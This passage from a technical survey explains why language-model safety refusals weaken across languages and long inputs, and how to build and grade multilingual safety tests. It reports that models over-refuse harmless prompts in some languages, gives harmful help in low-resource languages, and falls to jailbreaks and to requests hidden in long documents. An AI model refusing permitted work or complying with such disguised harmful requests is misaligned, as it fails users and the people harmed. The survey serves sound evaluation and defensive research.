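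The steering test used a small classifier trained to label prompts as harmful or harmless from the model's activations. If a prompt was labelled harmful, the method added the direction while the model generated its answer, and otherwise removed it. The method used examples from high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and the test compared it with two existing steering methods that had the same data. Selectivity here is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, averaged over six low-resource languages and three models.

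| Method | Selectivity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No steering | 34.0 |
| New method | 54.5 |
| CAST | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 6.8 |

The new method refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones. AdaSteer did badly because it refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

The gain of about 20 points is good evidence that many failures, though not all, happen between detecting harm and refusing. Of the harmful prompts that still got through in Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% as harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them correctly, and they got through despite the steering. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two types. Llama was also the only model that did worse with steering than without it when the classifier had no examples from the target language.

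Unlike the AUC, the refusal rates depend on the grader. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, whose grades matched people's on 92.5% of 600 answers and erred towards counting answers as refusals. By those grades, Gemma failed to refuse 33% of harmful Yoruba prompts. Wang and colleagues, whose dataset Aziz's team extended, had used a different grader and got 57%.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar split in a much larger model, Sarvam-30B, which has 30 billion parameters and was built for English and the major languages of India. In its middle layers, the harm direction in English was almost the same as in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The change that produced a refusal came in later layers and was nearly at a right angle to the harm direction.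 In those layers, the parts of the network that responded most to harm were largely different in each language.

Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction at every step while the model wrote its answer. This restored refusal for 65% of the harmful prompts that the model had been answering, and made it refuse only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size restored refusal for about 13% of the harmful prompts, so the effect did not come only from disturbing the model.

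### The case against a shared signal of harm

Oppong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They translated harmful prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, had native speakers correct them, and measured how much of the English refusal direction survived:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%$$

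A score of 100% means harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative score means the harmful prompts lie on the harmless side. Of the 12 combinations of model and language in the main results, 11 scored below 10%, and six of those were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

These figures and an AUC above 0.85 could both be correct for the same language, because retention measures how strong the signal is, while AUC measures how well it sorts the prompts. Sorting can still be nearly perfect in a language that keeps only 5% of the English signal if the signal varies very little among prompts of the same kind.

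That doesn't explain the negative scores, because a direction that sorts prompts correctly should give a positive score. The two teams' results differ for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen, and for Amharic in Llama. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages to find their direction and measured each model at the layer where removing it reduced refusals most, which was layer 10 for Llama. Oppong and colleagues used only English and took their main figures from layer 16 in every model. The layer matters, since Ivanova found that the Bashkir signal in Qwen2.5 14B aligned best with English around layers 35 to 40, while the standard measurement was at layer 30. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Aziz's team measured Qwen at layer 15, next to Oppong's layer 16. The two teams also used different prompts.

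Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin a response with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent, and got an average of about 1%. This measure misses refusals that are worded differently. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that Amharic, which splits into many small tokens, may distort the geometry. In one of their examples, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, which fits the idea of an action failure well.

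Much of the disagreement is probably due to how well each model knows the language. Sarvam-30B was built for Indian languages, and its signal of harm is strong in all five tested. By contrast, in *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) could read harmfulness from the activations of three small models in most of 18 languages, but their results for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in the late layers.

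### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

People testing a closed model can't see its activations, but they can still learn something about causes from its answers if they collect enough of them. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They took 315 harmful prompts from the MultiJail dataset, each in ten languages, and gave each prompt ten times in each language to 61 model configurations. The configurations covered 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them tested at four settings for output randomness.

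To analyse the answers, they borrowed item response theory from educational testing, which estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as a correct one:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

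| Symbol | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| γ | Language | How much harder the language makes every prompt |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
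| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and everything else is 0. The probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 0.88. If the same prompt is put in another language where γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.9, the probability falls to σ(2 − 1.2) = σ(0.8), or 0.69. A violation rate would show only the change of 19 percentage points. In the model, a quarter of the added difficulty comes from the language in general (γ) and the rest from this prompt in particular (τ).

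English is the reference language, so its γ, δ and τ are all zero. In the other languages, raising γ by 0.5 and lowering every τ by 0.5 leaves the predictions unchanged, so the model can't separate the two without a further constraint. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed about equally hard in every language and held their τ close to zero. In tests on simulated data, this selection worked well when as many prompts got easier in translation as got harder. When half of all prompts got harder and none got easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were biased, which is worse than picking at random. The separate estimates of γ and τ are therefore less certain than their sum.

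The language and the type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. Languages do have general effects, but the remaining gaps are mostly specific to individual prompts, so studying theft prompts closely in Swahili may not help much in predicting which theft prompts will fail in Javanese. Results from other languages still help with prediction overall. When one language was left out entirely, the statistical model's predictions for it had an AUC of 0.875, because weak language models and difficult prompts tend to remain so in any language.

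Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts, so running each prompt once will give a noisier result in Javanese than in English.

### Models that are least safe in English

English had the highest violation rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. The count stayed between 19 and 22 when Zhang and colleagues refitted their statistical model with each of the other languages as the reference. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so it is fairer to count separate models, and English had the highest rate in six of 16.

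Grok accounts for most of the effect. Its violation rate across configurations was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the eight configurations without extended reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so it matters little in practice that DeepSeek was least safe in English.

Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of this, such as a request for a translation or an answer unrelated to the prompt. These appeared in 2.2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. After they removed those answers, English was still at 22.3%, against 12.5% to 16.1% for the other three. However, the check counted every refusal of a harmful request as evidence of understanding, so a model that refused because it recognised one alarming word in a Bengali prompt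 would have passed. The team also ran the full audit only on Grok.

The result recurred on a second dataset, XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. Eight Grok configurations were no longer among them, and eight from OpenAI now were. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a Llama model also failed most often in English on two sets of prompts, while Olmo and two Apertus models failed more often in nearly every language the prompts were translated into. Wang and colleagues, however, had found English the safest of 14 languages for Llama 3.1 8B. Whether a model is least safe in English seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model.

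Nobody has explained the reversal yet. The prompts in both of Zhang's datasets were originally written in English, so they may work better in English. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, because the same prompts produced the opposite pattern in other model families. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot treat the English violation rate as a lower limit for other languages.

### Mistranslated prompts and unfamiliar concepts

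Bad translation was a minor cause on average. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.10 between τ and automatic measures of translation quality, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ. The automatic measures matched native speakers' ratings only loosely, but those ratings, which covered 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, were even less closely related to τ.

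A few bad translations had a large effect on the study's results. The Bengali version of a prompt about hot-wiring a car asked how to warm one up, and another translation changed illegal drugs to medicine. A model that gives a helpful answer to such a prompt may look unsafe when it has only answered a harmless question. The hot-wiring prompt alone, in seven languages, produced seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study. It also helped make theft the harm with the largest gap, so that ranking deserves some caution. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they rated, although the dataset was supposed to contain human translations.

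Some prompts had large gaps despite perfect translations. Native speakers examined 30 of them and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as references to the FBI or to American Social Security numbers. Five of the 12 also came across differently, for instance as less threatening. These mismatches may explain some of the gaps, but the study gives no comparable figure for prompts with small gaps, where mismatches may be just as common.

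Studies that rewrite prompts for a local culture don't show a consistent effect either. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, localised prompts succeeded less often than plain translations against most of the seven models, but more often against two. Oppong and colleagues found that literal and localised prompts produced activations that pointed in almost the same direction within each language, and that both retained little of the English signal. Culture may matter more for the local harms that translated tests miss.

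### Which causes have good support

The best-supported explanation is that, in some languages, the model's activations represent a request as harmful but the model doesn't refuse it. Two teams, working with different models and languages, restored many of the missing refusals by changing the activations directly. The evidence is strongest for languages the model handles reasonably well. For languages it handles very poorly, such as Twi or Zulu in small models, weak comprehension and a weak or missing harm signal are at least as likely to be the cause.

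A lack of safety data may well cause both problems, but the evidence here is indirect. A direct test would be to add safety examples in one language, hold everything else fixed and see whether refusals improve. Mistranslation is known to cause individual false alarms, but there is little evidence that it explains the differences in general. Cultural mismatch is a plausible cause but has had little direct testing. None of the five causes explains why some models do worst in English.

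A developer can narrow down the cause for its own model with fairly little work. It should first have a native speaker read the prompts with the largest gaps between languages, since a mistranslation takes minutes to spot. Then it should ask the model harmless questions on the same subjects in the same language. If the answers are poor, poor comprehension is a likely cause. If the answers are good, a developer with access to the model's activations can check whether they separate harmful from harmless prompts. If they do, a few dozen examples in the language may be enough to improve refusals, as they were for Llama in the steering test. If they don't, the model probably needs to learn more of the language before safety training in it will work well.

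## Building and grading a multilingual safety test

A multilingual safety test needs prompts in each language and a reliable way to grade the answers. Both tend to be worse outside English, and their faults can look like a difference in the model's behaviour. If a translator softens the harmful requests, or the grader misses half the harmful answers, the model will seem safer in that language than it is.

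### Four ways to obtain prompts

Most developers start from their existing English prompts. They can run these through translation software, pay people to translate them, or pay for transcreation, which means rewriting each prompt with local names, laws and institutions while keeping its harmful intent. They can also ask native speakers to write new prompts with no English original.

| Method | Cost | Comparability with English | Typical faults |
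|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Very low, until someone checks the results | High in principle, but errors reduce it | Softened or changed intent, wrong dialect or script |
| Human translation | Moderate: a translator and a reviewer for each language | High | Foreign references, stiff wording, no purely local harms |
| Transcreation | Higher: the translator must also know local law and customs | Moderate, because details change | Prompts that become more or less harmful than the original |
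| Native authorship | Highest: writers must know the language and the type of harm | Low, unless someone also translates the prompts into English | Uneven difficulty, small numbers, one author's habits |

Translation software makes many more mistakes in some languages than in others. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a benchmark of 45,000 entries in 12 languages, reports errors in 71% of a language model's unaided Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. A single wrong word can spoil a prompt. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), one Malay translation turned "forge", as in forging someone's handwriting, into a neutral word for copying. Machine translations into Cantonese in the same exercise kept drifting into Mandarin and needed heavy editing.

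To reduce such errors, Ning and colleagues had a model check each translation against a list of requirements, such as keeping the harmful intent and suiting the local culture. A model then rewrote the translations that scored below a threshold, and people reviewed and corrected the results. The error rate fell to 12% in Bengali and 3% in Malay. The remaining errors in Bengali could easily hide or create a difference of a few percentage points between languages.

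In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), researchers with regional expertise wrote 500 English prompts on subjects such as caste, religious hatred and health misinformation. Native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, for a total of 6,000 prompts. Reviewers checked 720 of the translations and replaced 28, or 3.9%. If the unchecked translations have the same error rate, about 200 faulty prompts remain in the benchmark. The design is a sensible compromise, because the prompts deal with local harms and still have the same content in every language.

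Even a perfect translation can test the wrong thing if the law differs between countries. One prompt in the joint exercise concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's work. The Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which that copyright had expired, so supplying *The Waste Land* would have been legal. A transcreator would have chosen a poet whose work was still in copyright.

Native prompts may also be harder for a model to handle safely. Ning and colleagues report that Jain and colleagues found in 2024 that naturally occurring text drew more toxic output from models than translated text did. A test made only of translations may therefore understate the violation rate. Ning and colleagues collected native text from web forums and social media and used two safety classifiers to pick out the harmful parts. This is cheaper than hiring writers, but it misses any harms the classifiers fail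 to recognise, which are the ones a new test most needs to include.

Prompts written in a new language should be compared with English prompts of the same style. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote 14 harmful prompts in each of four West African languages: Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the English prompts but only 35% to 55% of the others. However, the English prompts were blunt requests, while the others used a pretext such as role play or folklore research, so the test can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the pretext. The program that detected refusals also searched for English phrases such as "I can't", so it would have counted a long refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The gap may be real, but this test is weak evidence of its size. Translating the West African prompts into English, pretext included, would have given a fairer comparison.

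For most developers, the best plan is probably a core set of human-translated prompts with the same content in every language, plus a smaller set for each language of prompts originally written in that language. Developers should report scores for the two kinds of prompts separately. LinguaSafe combines native and adapted text into one vulnerability score, where lower is better, which makes its results hard to interpret. English had the best score for only four of the nine models. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 16.2 in Czech and 30.5 in Hungarian. The model may be less safe in Hungarian, or the Hungarian prompts may have been harder.

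Every extra language also exposes dangerous material to more people. A prompt that tests knowledge of biological weapons may contain details that would help someone build one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such details can leak through unvetted translators, translation services and grading platforms. Export-control law may also bar the best-qualified translator from reading the prompts.

### Dialect, script and mixed language

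A translator has to choose one variety of a language, and the test results may not hold for the others. Cantonese is mainly a spoken language with no standard written form, so the translators in the joint exercise used Hong Kong usage in traditional characters. For Farsi they chose formal language, which differs substantially from the informal language that native speakers may well use with a model.

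Under the exercise's guidelines, translators left names and most technical terms in English. This kept the prompts consistent, but the Farsi prompts then mixed two scripts that run in opposite directions. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi answers couldn't tell how much the mixture had affected them.

It is better to test mixed language deliberately. A developer could take 50 of its core prompts and have a native speaker write each one in four versions: formal, informal, in Latin letters, and mixed with English the way people mix the two online. All four make the same request, so a consistent difference in the answers probably comes from the form. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by dialect or script where relevant, and varying the user's fluency and expertise as well as the language. In Thai, for example, a learner and a chemist would word the same request very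 differently.

### Harmless prompts in every language

Each language also needs its own harmless prompts, because a model that refuses too much in one language will look safe there. A quarter of the IndicSafe prompts, 125 in each language, are harmless controls. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. On LinguaSafe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had much better vulnerability scores in Thai (5.9) and Arabic (7.0) than in English (14.0), but it was oversensitive to harmless material in those two languages. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training data may have had too few borderline examples in Thai and Arabic.

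Many easy controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala, will catch only extreme over-refusal. Borderline prompts are more informative but the hardest to translate. A good translator may replace "steal the spotlight" with a local idiom that has nothing to do with theft, and the prompt then no longer tests whether the model overreacts to alarming words. Native speakers should write these prompts from scratch, using words that sound alarming in their own language.

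It also helps to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar length and style on the same subject. If a model refuses both a request for help poisoning someone and a question about which household products are poisonous, it is reacting to the subject rather than the harm.

### Gaps in the existing benchmarks

Public benchmarks can't meet all these needs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, those that cover many languages tend to focus on harms such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety, and few cover weapons or advanced cyberattacks. Many also rely on translation from English. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, assesses 12 harm areas but only in Chinese, French and English, with five more languages planned.

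Ning and colleagues found similar gaps in earlier datasets. RTP-LX covers 28 languages but contains no native text, while Aya Red-teaming accounts for culture but has only about 8,000 prompts. IndicSafe consists of single questions with short answers, so it can't show whether a model still refuses in Hindi after an hour of chat. It leaves long conversations to future work.

Public benchmarks can also leak into training data, which may distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model saw an English benchmark during training and now refuses those prompts very reliably. The leak may raise its refusal rate less on the translated prompts, making the gap between English and the other languages look larger than it is. If translated copies leaked too, the gap can look smaller than it is. A developer can check by writing a few dozen new prompts of the same kind in each language. If the model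 refuses the old prompts much more often than the new ones, the old score is suspect.

### Where model judges and people disagree

A test in ten languages can produce tens of thousands of answers, so most developers use a model judge to grade them. In February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* announced a joint exercise to find out how far such a judge can be trusted. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

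The participants produced more than 6,000 new translations, creating a test in ten languages, including English. The test covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third model and native speakers grade the answers. The native speakers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models did worst on jailbreaking. In Japanese, 63.7% of attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded, compared with 26.3% in English.

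The judge and the native speakers disagreed on more than 5% of grades in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%, Mandarin at 10.6%, and Farsi, French and Korean at between 6.7% and 8.9%.

Many of the disagreements did not concern harm. In the 800 Japanese answers for which Vij and colleagues give full counts, the judge and the graders disagreed 59 times about whether an answer was acceptable and 159 times about whether an acceptable answer was a refusal. Someone who wants to know how many harmful answers a judge misses needs the two counts separately.

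When the disagreement did concern harm, it was usually because the answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway. The judge often rated these answers safe because of the warning. In Telugu, it rated step-by-step advice on making a deceptive advertisement as safe because the answer ended with a short section on ethics. In Farsi, it failed to recognize refusals unless they came at the beginning. This is a serious weakness because Farsi answers often explain first and decline later, or never say "I cannot".

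Irrelevant details could also sway the judge. It accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who defended his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name. Vij and colleagues suggest trying several judge models, wordings and instruction languages before choosing a setup, and automatically sending borderline cases to people.

Human graders are imperfect too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Graders in different countries could also differ in how strictly they judged the same content. The French grader rejected an answer about getting round copyright protection as too detailed, while the English grader accepted a similar one. Even so, more than 80% of the differences in acceptability between English and the other languages came from real differences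 in the answers.

The same network later ran a third exercise, which tested agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. One automated judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so a developer can't apply the same adjustment to the judges' grades in every language.

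Agent tests are also harder to translate. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the agent will fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Even in English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Pass rates averaged 46% for one model and 23% for the other, but these failures make them a poor measure of how often the agents did harm.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample. However, it is mainly about measuring capabilities and does not cover refusal testing.

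### Refusal or incomprehension

A model that misunderstands a harmful request will often give a harmless answer, and a grader who can choose only between "safe" and "unsafe" will mark it safe. In the joint exercise, one model passed a French test because it decoded a cipher wrongly and didn't understand the question. Another, asked in Farsi about creating malware, gave general advice on software development. In Telugu, a model declined to discuss a schoolboy's private life, but only after garbling his name and school. These answers are not evidence that safety training works in those languages.

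The graders added a "not applicable" label during the exercise, and Vij and colleagues recommend further categories. A developer could use these five:

| Label | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines the actual request, with or without reasons |
| Safe answer | Deals with the actual request without giving harmful help |
| Violation | Gives harmful help, even if it also gives a warning |
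| Misunderstanding | Deals with a different request |
| Unintelligible | Makes no sense, or only repeats the prompt |

Misunderstood prompts can make a model look safer than it may be once its language skills improve. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts in Telugu. It gives 5 harmful answers and 55 refusals or safe answers, and misunderstands the other 40. Its violation rate is 5%, but among the prompts it understood, the rate is 5 out of 60, or 8.3%. If the developer improves the model's Telugu and changes nothing else, the violation rate could rise towards 8.3%. The developer should publish both rates and the share of prompts that the model misunderstood.

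Graders need to record the language of each reply separately. One model in the joint exercise answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Another answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. A reply in English doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the prompt, and a harmful reply in English still counts as a violation because the user can translate it. But a refusal in English, with advice on where to find help, is of little use to someone who reads only Telugu. Seah and colleagues scored reply language and comprehensibility separately. One of their agents replied in the right language at least 99% of the time, while the other did so only about half the time in Telugu.

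Some answers, such as short refusals, remain hard to classify. A model may refuse because it understood the request or because it recognised a single alarming word. To tell which, the grader can look at how the model handled the paired harmless prompt, or ask it in a fresh conversation to explain what the harmful prompt means. If the model refuses the harmless prompt too, or explains the harmful one wrongly, the grader can't infer much about its judgement from the refusal. Models in the joint exercise almost never said they didn't understand Telugu, although the Canadian team thought this would have been the most appropriate answer to most of the prompts.

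### Comparing labels across languages

Unclear labels also make a model look inconsistent. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had GPT-4o label 60,000 answers from ten models as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers got the same label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. The researchers conclude that safety training does not transfer reliably between languages.

That conclusion is probably right, but the 12.8% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. One different label out of 12 is enough to break the agreement. If a model's answers got their usual label about 84% of the time in each language, independently, all 12 labels would match for only about 13% of prompts. The judge's own mistakes have the same effect. With a perfectly consistent model and a judge that mislabelled one answer in ten at random, the result would be

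$$0.9^{12} \approx 28\%.$$

The labels also overlap. GPT-4o's instructions defined "safe" to include an appropriate refusal, but "refusal" was also a separate label, so two identical refusals could count as a disagreement. "Unsafe" included factual errors, so a model that knew less in Odia could get more "unsafe" labels there. Answers also stopped at 200 tokens, so more of them would be incomplete in a language that needs more tokens per word, and an incomplete answer could count as "ambiguous". The models got more "ambiguous" labels in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, although the token limit may not be the reason.

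A looser measure, which requires only a majority of languages to agree, gave 63.3% on harmful prompts. Most developers would learn more by comparing each language's violation and false refusal rates, because exact agreement doesn't show whether a changed label made anyone less safe.

### Checking the judge in each language

To find out how well a judge works in Thai, a developer has to compare its grades with those of Thai speakers. At least two native speakers should grade the same sample of answers, without seeing the judge's grades or which model wrote each answer. In the second joint exercise, the graders could see both, and seeing the judge's grades may have biased them towards those grades. For this reason, Seah and colleagues kept the judges' grades out of the main grading sheet in the third exercise.

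Simple agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and the person give the same grade, can be misleading when most answers are safe. A judge that calls everything safe will agree with people 95% of the time if 5% of the answers are unsafe. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person assigned their grades independently, each at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

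Sensitivity and specificity measure the judge's two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. The table gives both, along with agreement and kappa, for the 800 Japanese answers, treating the native speakers' grades as correct. The agreement, kappa and sensitivity figures can be calculated from the counts that Vij and colleagues published.

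| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |
| Specificity | 100% | 100% |

For Model 1, people rejected 20.25% of the answers and the judge rejected 10.25%. By chance, they would both reject 2.1% and both accept 71.6%, so $p_e$ is about 0.737. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.737) / (1 − 0.737), or 0.62.

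The judge agreed with people more often on Model 2 only because that model gave fewer unacceptable answers, and the judge still missed almost two-thirds of them. A screening tool should above all avoid missing harmful answers, and this one missed more than half. The Japanese team nevertheless considered it promising for screening because it raised no false alarms.

The judge also missed more than half of Model 1's refusals, finding 67 of the 152 that people counted. A false refusal rate based on its grades would probably be much too low, so a developer should also validate the judge on harmless prompts.

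In IndicSafe, kappa between GPT-4o and human graders ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Kappa among the human graders was 0.67, so in Hindi GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, though. In a separate check of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 unsafe answers marked safe and 15 harmless ones marked unsafe. GPT-4o also graded GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family. Vij and colleagues chose a judge unrelated to the models under test, in case a judge favoured models from its own family.

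### Correcting the violation rate

If a developer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity in a language, it can estimate the true violation rate from the one that the judge reports. The observed rate has two parts: unsafe answers that the judge catches and safe answers that it wrongly flags. If $t$ is the true rate, then

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times t + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - t).$$

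Solving for $t$ gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test.

Suppose a judge reports that 4% of a model's answers are unsafe in both Spanish and Thai. Its specificity is 99% in both languages, but its sensitivity is 95% in Spanish and only 60% in Thai. The true rates are

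$$\frac{0.04 + 0.99 - 1}{0.95 + 0.99 - 1} \approx 3.2\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.04 + 0.99 - 1}{0.60 + 0.99 - 1} \approx 5.1\%.$$

The model is therefore about 60% more likely to give an unsafe answer in Thai, although the judge's grades show no difference. With 10,000 answers in each language, the counts would be as follows.

| | Spanish | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe answers | 319 | 508 |
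| Unsafe answers the judge flags | 303 | 305 |
| Safe answers the judge flags | 97 | 95 |
| Total flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Unsafe answers the judge misses | 16 | 203 |

To save money, a developer may ask native speakers to check only the answers the judge flagged. In this example, they would confirm about 76% of the flagged answers in both languages and conclude that the judge worked equally well in both. The two languages differ only in the 9,600 answers the judge passed, so the reviewers must sample those too. If they check a larger share of the flagged answers than of the passed ones, the developer has to weight the results to correct for this before calculating sensitivity.

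The correction is only as accurate as its estimates, and when violations are rare, small errors in specificity change the result a great deal. If the judge's specificity in Spanish were 97% instead of 99%, the true rate would be 1.1% rather than 3.2%. At 96%, false alarms alone could account for every flagged answer. A negative corrected rate means that at least one of the estimates is wrong or that the sample is too small.

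Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely because this requires enough unsafe answers. If the judge flagged 12 of the 20 unsafe answers in a Thai sample, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. The corrected rate could then range from 3.8% to 8.6%, even if everything else were certain. Reviewers can find more unsafe answers by grading more answers to the prompts that fail most often, again with suitable weighting.

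A judge's sensitivity may also change from one model to the next. In the Japanese data, the judge rejected 2.75% of Model 2's answers. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity measured on Model 1 gives 5.4%, but people rejected 7.5%. With so few unsafe answers, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. It could also mean that Model 2's harmful answers were harder to recognise, for instance because more of them began with a warning. A developer that retrains its model to give more warnings should check the judge again, since the measured violation rate could fall just because the judge misses more harmful answers.

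## Why safety behaviour changes with input length, and how to test it

A model may refuse a harmful request sent alone but answer the same request at the end of a 300-page document. The document makes the input longer, changes the position of the request, and may contain material on the same subject, and any of these differences could affect the answer. A developer who finds a higher violation rate in long inputs therefore has to find out which difference is responsible before deciding what to fix.

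### What a long input changes

One likely cause is that developers do most of their safety training on short inputs. Very few of the general fine-tuning examples for Llama 3.1 were long, so the model had little training in responding safely after a hundred thousand tokens of other text. As with languages, developers seldom publish enough about their safety data for outsiders to test this explanation.

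Models also become less reliable at ordinary tasks as inputs grow. *Context Rot* (2025), by Chroma, a company that works on search for AI applications, tested 18 models by hiding a fact in a long text and asking about it. Accuracy fell as irrelevant text was added, even though the fact and the question stayed the same. It fell faster when the question was worded less like the fact, and even one misleading sentence that resembled the right answer lowered it further. This loss of reliability can raise the violation rate, if a model overlooks the sentence that makes a request harmful, or lower it, if the model becomes too confused to give harmful help.

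A harmful request can also get a smaller share of the model's attention. In each attention calculation, the model spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it has read, with more weight on tokens that score higher for relevance. If a request has $n$ tokens, each scoring $s$ higher than the $N$ tokens around it, its share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{n e^{s}}{n e^{s} + N}.$$

Suppose $n$ is 100 and $e^{s}$ is 20. The request gets 67% of the attention weight with 1,000 other tokens in the input, 17% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The developer's safety instructions can lose attention in the same way. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports experiments in which attention to the start of the input shrank as the model's reasoning grew longer.

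This dilution isn't inevitable. If $s$ rose by 4.6, the request would get 67% of the weight even among 100,000 other tokens, and models that can find one planted fact in a long text must be doing something similar. Whether they do it for signs of harm probably depends on their training. To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, a tester can compare two inputs of the same length, one with a single unsafe passage surrounded by harmless text and the other filled with copies of that passage. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) made this comparison for safety filters.

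The position of the request matters in some tests but not in others. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that required tools, and two of the models got worse faster when long text came after the task description than when it came before. Chroma found no notable difference between 11 positions in its simple search task. A large gap between the instructions and the current step may be more of a problem for an agent, because it has to go back to its instructions at every step.

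A document on the same subject as the request can supply harmful details, so the model only has to summarise or rearrange them. It can also make the request look like ordinary work on a document. Anil and colleagues showed in 2024 that including many examples of unsafe behaviour in a prompt can also weaken refusals, and Meta addressed this weakness in Llama 3.1's safety training.

In a long conversation, the input includes the model's own earlier replies. If one of them partly helped with a harmful request, the next may continue from there. The user can also keep asking, and each attempt is another chance for the model to comply.

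### Four kinds of long test

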